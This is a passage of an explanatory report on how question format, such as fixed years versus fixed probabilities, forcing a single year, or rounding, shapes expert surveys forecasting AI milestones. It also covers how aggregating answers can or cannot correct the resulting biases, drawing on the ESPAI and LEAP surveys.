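# How Question Format Shapes Expert Forecasts of AI Progress, and What Aggregation Can Correct

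## What experts are asked and what their answers can tell us

Expert forecasts of AI progress are estimates, by AI researchers and other specialists, of when AI systems will reach a given capability. There is no established method for predicting AI progress, and these forecasts, many of which come from surveys, are one source of evidence about it. The answers depend in part on the elicitation format, which is how the survey asks for the forecast, including the quantity to estimate, the response scale, the options offered and any incentive. In 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers two similar questions, when machines would outperform people at every task and when they would do so in every occupation. The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

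### Beliefs about timing as curves

People rarely expect a milestone to arrive in one particular year and rule out all others. They find some years implausibly early and others quite likely. A cumulative distribution function (CDF) expresses such a belief in full. For each year t, it gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by then: F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year of arrival. The curve never falls, because a milestone reached by 2035 has also been reached by 2040. It need not reach 100%, because an expert may think the milestone might never arrive.

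Suppose that in 2026 an expert is forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Her curve shows the probability she gives to HLMI arriving by each year. It starts near zero, reaches 10% in 2030, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2042, 75% in 2060 and 90% in 2090, and then levels off at 95%. If we start from a probability and read off the year, we get a quantile. Her 10% quantile is 2030, her 50% quantile, or median, is 2042, and her 90% quantile is 2090. If we start from a year, we get her probability of HLMI by then, such as 30% by 2035. Her probability that HLMI arrives between 2035 and 2060 is 75% minus 30%, or 45%. The curve is steepest between 2030 and 2035, so the most likely individual years fall in that period, well before her median.

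The answer to any one question shows only part of this curve. A second expert might also have a median of 2042, but with a 10% quantile of 2038 and a 90% quantile of 2048. A surveyor who asked both experts for their median would get the same answer, but one who asked for the probability of HLMI by 2035 would get 30% from the first and perhaps 2% from the second.

Surveyors therefore often ask for several points. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents to the HLMI question gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). Each respondent supplied three points, and the analysts reconstructed everything between and beyond them.

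A respondent's three points do not always form a valid cumulative distribution. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 196 of their 2,778 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time. Cumulative probabilities cannot fall, so they discarded those answers. Seven of the 196 also gave probabilities that added up to 100% across the three dates, as if the task were to divide 100% among the dates. Other respondents typed a calendar year where the question called for a number of years, or wrote "never". Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept these answers by converting the calendar years and entering "never" as 100 million years. Most respondents gave usable answers, but the errors suggest that some people, even in a quantitative field, do not find it natural to express a view about the future as a cumulative probability.

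### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happens. Informativeness is how much an answer narrows down what will happen, and the two can conflict. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2041, after one expert had said "between 2027 and 2150" and another had said "2033". The first expert was right, but a ministry deciding whether to start retraining workers now or in thirty years could not have used the answer. The second answer would have let the ministry set a budget and a timetable, but for a date eight years too early. An answer of "between 2036 and 2046" would have been both correct and usable. A narrow answer is informative only to the extent that it is also accurate, and its narrowness alone is not evidence that the expert knows more.

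Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if about 80% of her 80% ranges contain the true date. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen may still be perfectly calibrated. Only a long record could show whether she is.

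Hardly any such record exists for long-range AI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND, drafted by language models under the direction of human researchers. It counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A question about HLMI will resolve at most once, too few times to establish anyone's calibration.

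Comparing question formats gives a partial check on forecasts before the outcome is known. If two similar groups of experts give dates decades apart for nearly the same event, at least one of the combined dates must be well off. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that when seemingly unimportant changes to a question greatly change the responses, even the aggregate answer is probably not an accurate guide. They also note that their respondents are experts in AI but, to their knowledge, have no unusual skill at forecasting. However, they add that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields, and that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. These points are compatible, and how much the weaknesses limit the value of the aggregate depends on whether the experts' errors are scattered or shared.

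### Scoring a forecast

When an event does resolve, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The most common rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives a 70% chance that a system will pass a test by the end of 2027 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the system passes by then and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

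The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster's expected score is best when they report what they believe. Suppose the expert believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on her report, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 70% and reports it, she expects a score of 0.21. If she instead exaggerates to 90% or hedges to 50%, she expects 0.25.

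Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, the same expert would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would expect to score better by overstating her confidence.

The score also separates calibration from informativeness. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.25. A colleague who says 80% on half of the days and 20% on the rest, when it does rain at those rates, is equally well calibrated but averages a better score of 0.16, only because his forecasts distinguish wetter days from drier ones.

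### The two main sources of data

Much of the direct evidence on how AI experts respond to different question formats comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times. The project invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, and in 2023 it expanded from two venues to six. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

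| Wave | People invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 1,580 |

For the 2023 wave, the team found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and got a response rate of 15%. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports a 10% rate for the 2024 wave. Invitations to 19,874 addresses brought 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team excluded people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so even the newest wave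 describes opinion from well before the current generation of AI systems.

At these response rates, the people who answer may differ from those who do not. AI Impacts kept the invitation vague, describing the topic in 2023 as the future of AI progress, so that strong views about AI risk would have less influence on who took part. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one group of 1,003 addresses and nothing to another of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The payment did not depend on the forecasts, so the survey did not use a scoring rule.

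Some imbalance remained in the sample. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier, which suggests that a fully representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date. Portfolio adds that, according to the survey's authors, the 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

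These gaps affect the level of the dates but matter much less for comparisons between formats, because ESPAI assigns respondents to question versions at random. In 2023 it randomly gave each person either the question on HLMI, which 1,714 people answered, or the one on full automation of labor (FAOL), which 774 answered. FAOL is the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also received four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, so each task drew around 250 estimates. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. Since the groups differ only by chance, a large difference between their answers is evidence about the questions they received, including any accompanying instructions and preceding items.

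A separate random draw assigned people in equal proportions to the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format. To minimise confusion, Grace and colleagues kept each person in the same format for every timing question. Because nobody answered the same question both ways, the data can show how far apart the two groups are on average, but not which individuals would have contradicted themselves or by how much.

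The second source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it aims to map the full range of views among experts and the general public, which little earlier work had done systematically. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Members of the public answer as a comparison group. The surveys are monthly, while ESPAI waves have been one to six years apart.

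LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed the first wave about nine months earlier. Their answers can show whether individuals changed their minds, whereas a shift between two ESPAI waves could in principle reflect a change in who responded. Some LEAP questions will soon have an answer. In April and May 2026, for instance, panelists forecast the length of software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year.

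LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same wave illustrates how a published date depends on the part of the curve that a question covers. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for the year, assuming this would happen. The median expert answers were 80% for the first part and 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the second. An expert who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of the event by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%, and by 2065 at 60%. Her overall median would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065, although a headline would give the date as 2050.

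### From question to published date

A forecast passes through four stages before publication. First, the survey designers write a question that defines the milestone and sets the response format. The expert then translates a belief, which may be vague, into the few numbers that the format allows. Next, the analysts fit a curve to those numbers. ESPAI uses a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Finally, the analysts combine the experts' curves, which ESPAI does by averaging the probabilities at each year, and take the headline date from the combined curve.

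Question format affects the first two stages, while any correction through aggregation comes in the last. Averaging can bring the error close to zero if half of the experts answer ten years too early and half ten years too late. But if the question leads all of them to answer ten years too late, the average will also be ten years too late, however many experts take part.

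## Asking for a single year

The simplest question about a milestone is "In what year do you expect it to happen?" An expert whose belief is a probability distribution over years has to reduce it to a single year, and the question doesn't specify how. Two experts with identical beliefs may therefore name different years, and anyone who sees only their answers will think they disagree.

### Mode, median and mean

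An expert asked for a single year might reasonably name the most likely year (the mode), the year by which the probability reaches 50% (the median), or the average of all possible years weighted by their probabilities (the mean). These are the same when a belief is symmetrical, but beliefs about a future technology usually are not, because the milestone cannot arrive before today and might arrive very late.

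A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such a belief. It treats the logarithm of the waiting time as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the median wait is m years, then

mode = m·e^(−σ²) and mean = m·e^(σ²/2).

With a median of 20 years and σ = 1, the mode is about 7 years and the mean about 33. An expert who holds this belief in 2026 could answer 2033, 2046 or 2059, depending on whether she reports the mode, median or mean. She gives the milestone a 16% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 69% chance by 2059. If σ were 0.3, the three waits would be about 18, 20 and 21 years, and the choice would hardly matter. An expert's reading of the question therefore affects her answer more when she is more uncertain.

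Her best answer also depends on which error she wants to avoid. The mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and the mode gives the best chance of being almost exactly right. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) found in experiments that laypeople making point predictions care more about being right than about their average error. If AI experts share that preference, their single years will lie nearer the mode, and so earlier than their medians. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI timelines.

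Economists provide better evidence on what professionals do. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its panel for point forecasts of output growth and inflation and also for the probabilities of different ranges, so researchers can compare each forecaster's two answers. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) found that most point forecasts were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode.

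The result is only partly reassuring for AI forecasts. A forecaster's mode, median and mean for next year's inflation are likely to be close together, so an answer near all three doesn't show which one she would give if they were 26 years apart. The favourable tilt is also an error that forecasters share, so averaging over more of them would not remove it. It isn't clear whether such a tilt would make AI forecasts too early or too late, since some experts would welcome an early date and others would dread it.

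Confusion between these summaries has already affected reporting on AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and released a new forecasting model about eight months later. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, then reported that the group had delayed its forecast. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the articles had compared its old modal year with new figures based on medians. The mode of such a forecast usually comes before the median, so the comparison exaggerates any delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years later if "2028" means the middle of that year. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians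 or its new mode very prominently.

### Precision the respondent did not choose

In conversation, people choose how exact to be. Someone estimating a drive can say "four to five hours" or "three to six hours". *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarser answer is more likely to be correct, but it gives the listener less information.

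They tested the idea in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants learned that the correct figure was 159 and then chose between two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the right answer.

To explain such choices, Yaniv and Foster measured an estimate's error relative to the precision it claimed:

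normalised error = |t − m| / g

The normalised error is |t − m|/g, where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range and g its width. It is 14/10, or 1.4, for the narrow estimate and 16/250, or about 0.06, for the wide one. In their model, people add a penalty for normalised error to a penalty for width. A simple version of the total is |t − m|/g + α·ln(g), where α is the weight the listener puts on informativeness. With this formula, any listener with an α above about 0.4 prefers "140–150".

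By the same formula, a speaker who expects to be off by E does best with an answer of width E/α, so the width should grow in proportion to the expected error. A listener can then use the width as a guide to how far off the answer may be.

People do seem to adjust their answers in roughly this way. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 44 University of Chicago students answered 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. Each question came with several scales, from a single interval covering the whole range down to very fine units. For a date, a student could circle a century or a decade, or write an exact year. Students were told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The table shows the share of correct answers on each scale when students chose it, and the share that would have been correct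 had they used it for every question. It leaves out the coarsest scale, on which every answer was correct.

| Scale | Correct when students chose it | Correct if used for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

Students who could choose how precisely to answer gave exact answers mostly to questions they knew something about, and more than half of those answers were right. The 5% is calculated from the students' best guesses, since nobody had to use the finest scale throughout. Even so, it indicates how much of the accuracy came from being allowed to answer vaguely.

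When a survey asks for a single year, every expert has to be equally precise. One expert would have said "the early 2040s" and another "some time this century", but both write 2042. Readers can then no longer judge from the precision of an answer how large an error to expect. This is the main drawback of forced precision, which means requiring a more exact answer than the respondent would have chosen to give.

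Research on memory suggests that asking for a single year causes the most trouble for people who know least. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people recalling facts also choose how coarse an answer to give by balancing accuracy against informativeness. But when people know little, there may be no answer that is both specific enough to be useful and coarse enough to give with confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could make them as coarse as they liked. A "don't know" option, when available, gave them a way to avoid this conflict. A compulsory single-year question allows neither a coarser answer nor a "don't know".

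A precise date is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the expert may simply have followed the instructions. Experts who choose their own precision also have a reason to be too exact. As Yaniv and Foster point out, listeners reward an informative answer immediately but can judge its accuracy only later. A forecast about AI in the 2040s may not be checked until after the expert has retired.

### Round years and round numbers of years

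Respondents who have to give an exact number often choose a round one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from the 2023 ESPAI survey. The figures below come from the fixed-probabilities format and cover both HLMI and FAOL.

| Milestone and probability | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
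| HLMI, 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| HLMI, 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| FAOL, 10% | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

Of these 18 values, 16 are multiples of five and 13 are multiples of ten. If respondents used every whole number equally often, only about one in five would be a multiple of five. The values are percentiles, not individual answers, so they do not give the share of respondents who rounded, but this many multiples of five would be very unlikely if most respondents had not rounded.

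Rounding makes the median date less sensitive to small changes in opinion. Suppose many respondents answer 20 years and the next cluster of answers is at 25. If everyone comes to expect the milestone two years later, most will still write 20, and the median will stay at 20. A slightly larger change might lead enough people to write 25 that the median jumps by five years.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a calendar year or a number of years. In 2023, "20 years" meant 2043, but an expert asked for a calendar year would more likely have written 2040, 2045 or 2050. The difference grows when a survey is repeated, because experts may give the same answer without reconsidering the question. After one year, repeating "20 years" makes the forecast date a year later, while repeating "2045" keeps the date and shortens the wait.

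### Published predictions reduced to single dates

Researchers can also derive single dates from predictions made in other forms. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950. Stuart Armstrong converted the 95 that concerned timing into one year each for the arrival of human-level AI (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012, *How We’re Predicting AI*). If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint. If it gave a year with 50% likelihood, he took that year, and for a collection of expert opinions he took the median expert's date. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He judged phrases such as "within thirty years" case by case, since they could mean either a range or an end date.

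Gaps of fifty years between the resulting dates were common, but 34 of the 95 dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala discussed the suspicion that this distance suits predictors because it makes their work seem relevant, while the date is too far off to embarrass them during their careers. They considered the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They also tested the idea that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

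The paper also became known for reporting that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. It placed 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions in the 16–25 year band. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this comparison to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether the predictor was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

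Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, using a wider band of 10 to 25 years. That band contained 54% of AGI researchers' predictions, 27% of other AI researchers', 47% of futurists' and 13% of everyone else's. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the cluster looks much weaker among other AI researchers than among AGI researchers or futurists.

Converting predictions to single dates may have created part of the cluster. If Armstrong read "within 40 years" as a range, the midpoint rule turned it into 20 years, and "within 50 years" became 25. Both fall in the band, although neither predictor named a date that close. Rounding could have the same effect, because people may naturally choose 20 or 25 even when they aren't trying to protect a reputation. We cannot distinguish these explanations from a real preference for dates about twenty years away using the count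 alone.

In the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts notes that speakers probably mean much the same by "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", but the midpoint rule could place the two predictions 50 years apart. AI Impacts removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, added some missing predictions and ended up with 65. It then recorded up to two dates for each statement: the earliest year at which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived, and the latest year at which it implied that AI was less likely than not to have arrived. "AI will not be here by 2080" supplies only the second. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method, so the choice of method changed the median by only a few years, though it could move a single entry by decades.

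Neither method can recover what the predictors left out. A person who expects AI by 2020 and is asked whether it will arrive by 2060 will say yes, and their prediction will be recorded as 2060. Armstrong's midpoints also hide uncertainty that some predictors stated. A prediction of "between 2030 and 2090" is recorded as 2060, just as a confident prediction of 2060 would be.

### Experts who think it may never happen

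An expert who must name a single year can't express the chance that the milestone never arrives. If she puts that chance at 30%, she might name a very distant year, or she might silently assume that the milestone will happen and give her best guess for when. If she thinks "never" is more likely than not, she has no median year to report, and even a small chance of "never" leaves her without a finite mean.

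ESPAI enters "never" as 100 million years, which can greatly inflate the mean. For a 50% chance of FAOL, Adamczewski reports a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. Three answers of "never" among roughly 390 respondents could produce a mean that large. The median is much safer because it depends only on "never" ranking later than every ordinary date.

LEAP's two-part AGI question of spring 2026 avoided the problem, because panelists could express their doubts in the first part and then give dates assuming the event would happen. The median expert answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, a conditional median of 2050 and a conditional 75% quantile of 2065.

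These answers put the overall median between 2050 and 2065. The overall probability is 80% of the conditional one, so it reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the median at about 2057. The true median is probably a little earlier, because the conditional curve seems to flatten over time, taking 11 years to climb from 25% to 50% and 15 years from 50% to 75%.

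The 2057 date usefully corrects the headline year, but it combines the panel's medians and isn't any individual's forecast. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40%, with conditional medians of 2040, 2060 and 2050 respectively. The medians are 80% and 2050, a pair that none of them gave. The third expert, at 40%, has no overall median before 2100. To find the typical expert's overall median, the analysts would have to combine each person's two answers before summarising the results.

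The two-part question also doesn't separate "after 2100" from "never" in the remaining 20%. That share may even include worlds in which AGI exists but most panelists don't agree that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

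### Disagreement and uncertainty

When many experts each give one year, a plot of the share whose date has passed by each year shows how much the experts differ from one another, but not how unsure each of them is. The plot can be mistaken for a forecast because it rises from 0% towards 100%, like a cumulative distribution.

A hundred experts might all have a median of 2045 for a milestone and still think it could easily come in 2030 or 2090. Their single-year answers would be identical, and the cumulative plot of those answers would jump from 0% to 100% in 2045, as if the date were certain. If a second panel's medians ran evenly from 2030 to 2060, but each expert was sure of her date to within a year, its plot would look far more uncertain, even though every member was more confident than anyone on the first panel.

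A standard result in statistics separates the two. If the analysts pick one expert at random and draw a date from her distribution, the variance of that date is

average variance within experts + variance between the experts' means.

Suppose that three experts' mean waits are 10, 20 and 30 years, and that each expert's own distribution has a standard deviation of 15 years. The standard deviation of the three means is about 8 years, but that of the three distributions combined is about 17. A survey that collected only the means would miss most of the uncertainty. In surveys of economists that collect both point forecasts and distributions, the spread of the point forecasts has tended to understate the uncertainty that the forecasters themselves report, although the two are generally positively correlated.

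"Half of experts expect HLMI by 2045" therefore describes a split in opinion, while "experts give HLMI a 50% chance by 2045" describes a probability. Adamczewski recommends reporting both the uncertainty and the disagreement, and advises against reducing the results to the year at which the probability reaches 50%. He combined the 2023 answers on HLMI and FAOL and found that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts gave it between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048.

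### The case for a single year

Single years remain common for good reasons. An expert can give one in a few seconds, which matters in a long survey with unpaid or lightly paid respondents. Anyone can compare two such forecasts without knowing what a quantile is. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed how its forecasters' views on AGI had changed since 2018, it used median dates because it had the most past data on them. Some early entries were still guesses, such as the median of "maybe" 2070 that it inferred from Kokotajlo's 2018 estimate of a 30% chance by 2040.

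Other people can also check a forecast that names a single year. Armstrong and Sotala identified 15 failed predictions because the predicted dates had passed. A forecast that AI will come "between 2027 and 2150" cannot fail in this way during the forecaster's lifetime. But a missed date does not prove that an individual expert's belief was unreasonable. If she named her median year, she thought there was a 50% chance that AI would arrive later.

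Even analysts who distrust single dates find them hard to avoid. Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to plan around point estimates, but their summary opens with the ESPAI median of 2047 and its 13-year shift from the previous survey. Citing the median this way is reasonable for readers who want to know whether opinion has moved.

A small change of wording removes part of the ambiguity. The question "By what year do you think there is a 50% chance that this will have happened?" asks for the median and leaves less room to give a mode or a mean. It also allows for "never", provided that the expert may say that no such year exists. A single year still doesn't show how uncertain she is on either side of it, and she would have to give at least one more point on the curve to show that.

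## Fixing the year or fixing the probability

The fixed-years format asks experts for probabilities, and the fixed-probabilities format asks them for dates. An expert with settled beliefs would describe the same curve in both. But in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, AI researchers' answers implied systematically later dates when the survey fixed the years. In 2023, the difference for HLMI was a factor of two.

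### Two readings of one curve

In the earlier example, an expert in 2026 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2090. With fixed probabilities, her answers are 4, 16 and 64 years. If a surveyor instead asks for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years, she reads the same curve at 2036, 2046 and 2066 and answers about 33%, 56% and 78%. All six points lie on one rising curve. The fixed-years question asks for F(t) and the fixed-probabilities question asks for F⁻¹(p), and whenever F(t) = p, F⁻¹(p) = t.

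Each ESPAI respondent answers in only one format, but we can compare the two groups without fitting any curves. If the median answer to "how many years until a 50% chance?" is 20, about half of that group would put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more, and about half at 50% or less, so their median probability for 20 years would be about 50%. Because ESPAI assigns the formats at random, the fixed-years group should also give a median of about 50% for 20 years, apart from chance variation.

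The formats do differ in convenience. An expert who thinks a milestone will never arrive can enter 0% for every year, but she has no correct answer when asked how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance. The drawback of fixed years is that "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each survey wave, so, as Adamczewski points out, analysts need a full probability curve for each respondent to compare answers across waves.

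### The ESPAI comparisons

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared the two formats in the 2016 survey. Recent surveys on HLMI had fixed the probabilities, while psychological research on forecasting had fixed the values. The 2016 survey did both, and the format affected the answers to all of its prediction questions, as it had in the pilot studies.

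AI Impacts named this pattern "chance date bias". In *Chance date bias*, it reported that AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, both gave consistently later forecasts when the question named a year. The workers' answers suggest that the effect is not limited to AI experts. AI Impacts called the evidence "modest" and said it had not seen the bias elsewhere. Grace and colleagues cite earlier forecasting research that found differences between the formats, so perhaps only the direction of the effect is new.

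A regression on the 2016 answers roughly estimates the size of the format effect. It modeled the logarithm of each respondent's median wait for HLMI, controlling for region, seniority, citations and gender. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34, which corresponds to waits about 29% shorter than under the fixed-years format (e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71). With a standard error of 0.17, the data were compatible with anything from almost no difference to waits about half as long (p = 0.044). Region mattered more, with researchers who had been undergraduates in North America giving waits nearly three times as long as those who had been undergraduates in Asia.

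The 2023 wave was much larger and gave a clearer result. The table shows the median raw answers, as Adamczewski tabulates them.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within the stated period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

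For HLMI, the 10% point moves from 5 years to 10 when the survey fixes the years instead of the probabilities, and the 50% point moves from 20 years to 40. The doubling is probably exact only because respondents gave round numbers, but rounding cannot explain a gap this large. For FAOL, the 10% point moves from 40 years to 50. The fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, when the median probability was only 10%, so they do not show when it would reach 50%.

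Answers varied much more among experts given the same format than between formats. In the fixed-years group, the 15th and 85th percentile answers were 4% and 75% for HLMI within 20 years, and 0% and 60% for FAOL within 50 years. We therefore can't infer much about the format from one expert's answer, and the effect appears only when we compare groups.

The combined curves show a similar gap. Grace and colleagues put the 50% point for HLMI at 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years. These figures are lower than the table's medians of 20 and 40 years mainly because they come from averages of the experts' curves. In the fixed-years group, the average probability was 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% at about 35 years. The analysts' gamma curves therefore did not create the later date.

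The 17-year gap is larger than the changes of opinion that usually make the news. The combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and Portfolio reports that it moved another five years earlier, to 2042, in the 2024 wave. Someone who compared a fixed-years survey with a later fixed-probabilities survey could mistake the difference in format for a sudden change of mind. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested the 13-year shift by comparing only respondents who had received fixed probabilities in both years. The shift was highly significant (p = 0.0001). Even the fixed-years group's 34-year figure in 2023 was below the 37-year figure for both formats combined in 2022.

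Questions about individual occupations show the same pattern at higher probabilities. One asked when machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. The median probability for 2043 was 50% in the fixed-years group, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% probability. For 2073, the fixed-years median was 90%, but more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier year for a 90% probability.

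### Doubts about how systematic the effect is

One reader of the 2016 results, commenting on an online forum, was not convinced that fixed years systematically produce later dates. The reader sampled ten forecasts for which both formats gave a figure on a ten-year timescale. Five were later with fixed years, including those for transcribing speech and composing a top-40 song. Three were the same in both formats, and two were earlier with fixed years.

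The sample is too small to settle the question. Excluding the three ties, five of the seven remaining forecasts went in the expected direction, and seven coin tosses would give at least five heads about 23% of the time. Each of these milestones also had only about 33 to 44 respondents, split between the two formats, so a few people could change the median. Ties are also likely when most people give round answers.

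The full-sample results deserve more weight. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question in 2023, and the difference had the same direction as in the two earlier waves. It also had the same direction for HLMI, FAOL and retail sales. The reader's count is a good reason not to assume that every narrow milestone shows the effect or apply the factor of two from HLMI to all of them, but it is weak evidence against an average effect across milestones.

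### Later curves and flatter curves

Several possible explanations for the difference predict different patterns along the curve. Some predict that the fixed-years curve will be later at every probability. Others predict only that it will be flatter, reaching 10% earlier than the fixed-probabilities curve and 90% later, and crossing it somewhere in the middle.

AI Impacts describes the fixed-years curves from 2016 as consistently "a little flatter", but a curve can be both flatter and later. If every date is twice as far away, the curve also climbs half as fast. The low end distinguishes a curve that is only flatter from one that is also later. In 2023, the fixed-years group's 10% date for HLMI was later (10 years instead of 5), so an explanation that predicts only a flatter curve cannot fully explain the difference.

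**Anchoring** is the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. With fixed years, that number might be one of the years in the question. Respondents could assume that the surveyors chose 10, 20 and 50 years because these cover the plausible period, and move their forecasts towards them. This would make forecasts for nearby milestones later and forecasts for distant ones earlier. The retail answers fit this explanation, because most of the fixed-probabilities group expected even odds before 2043. The FAOL answers do not fit it, because the fixed-probabilities group put even odds at 70 years, beyond the last year offered, and anchoring should therefore have made the fixed-years group's forecasts earlier. Instead, the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance within 50 years, lower than the roughly 23% implied by a straight line through the fixed-probabilities medians.

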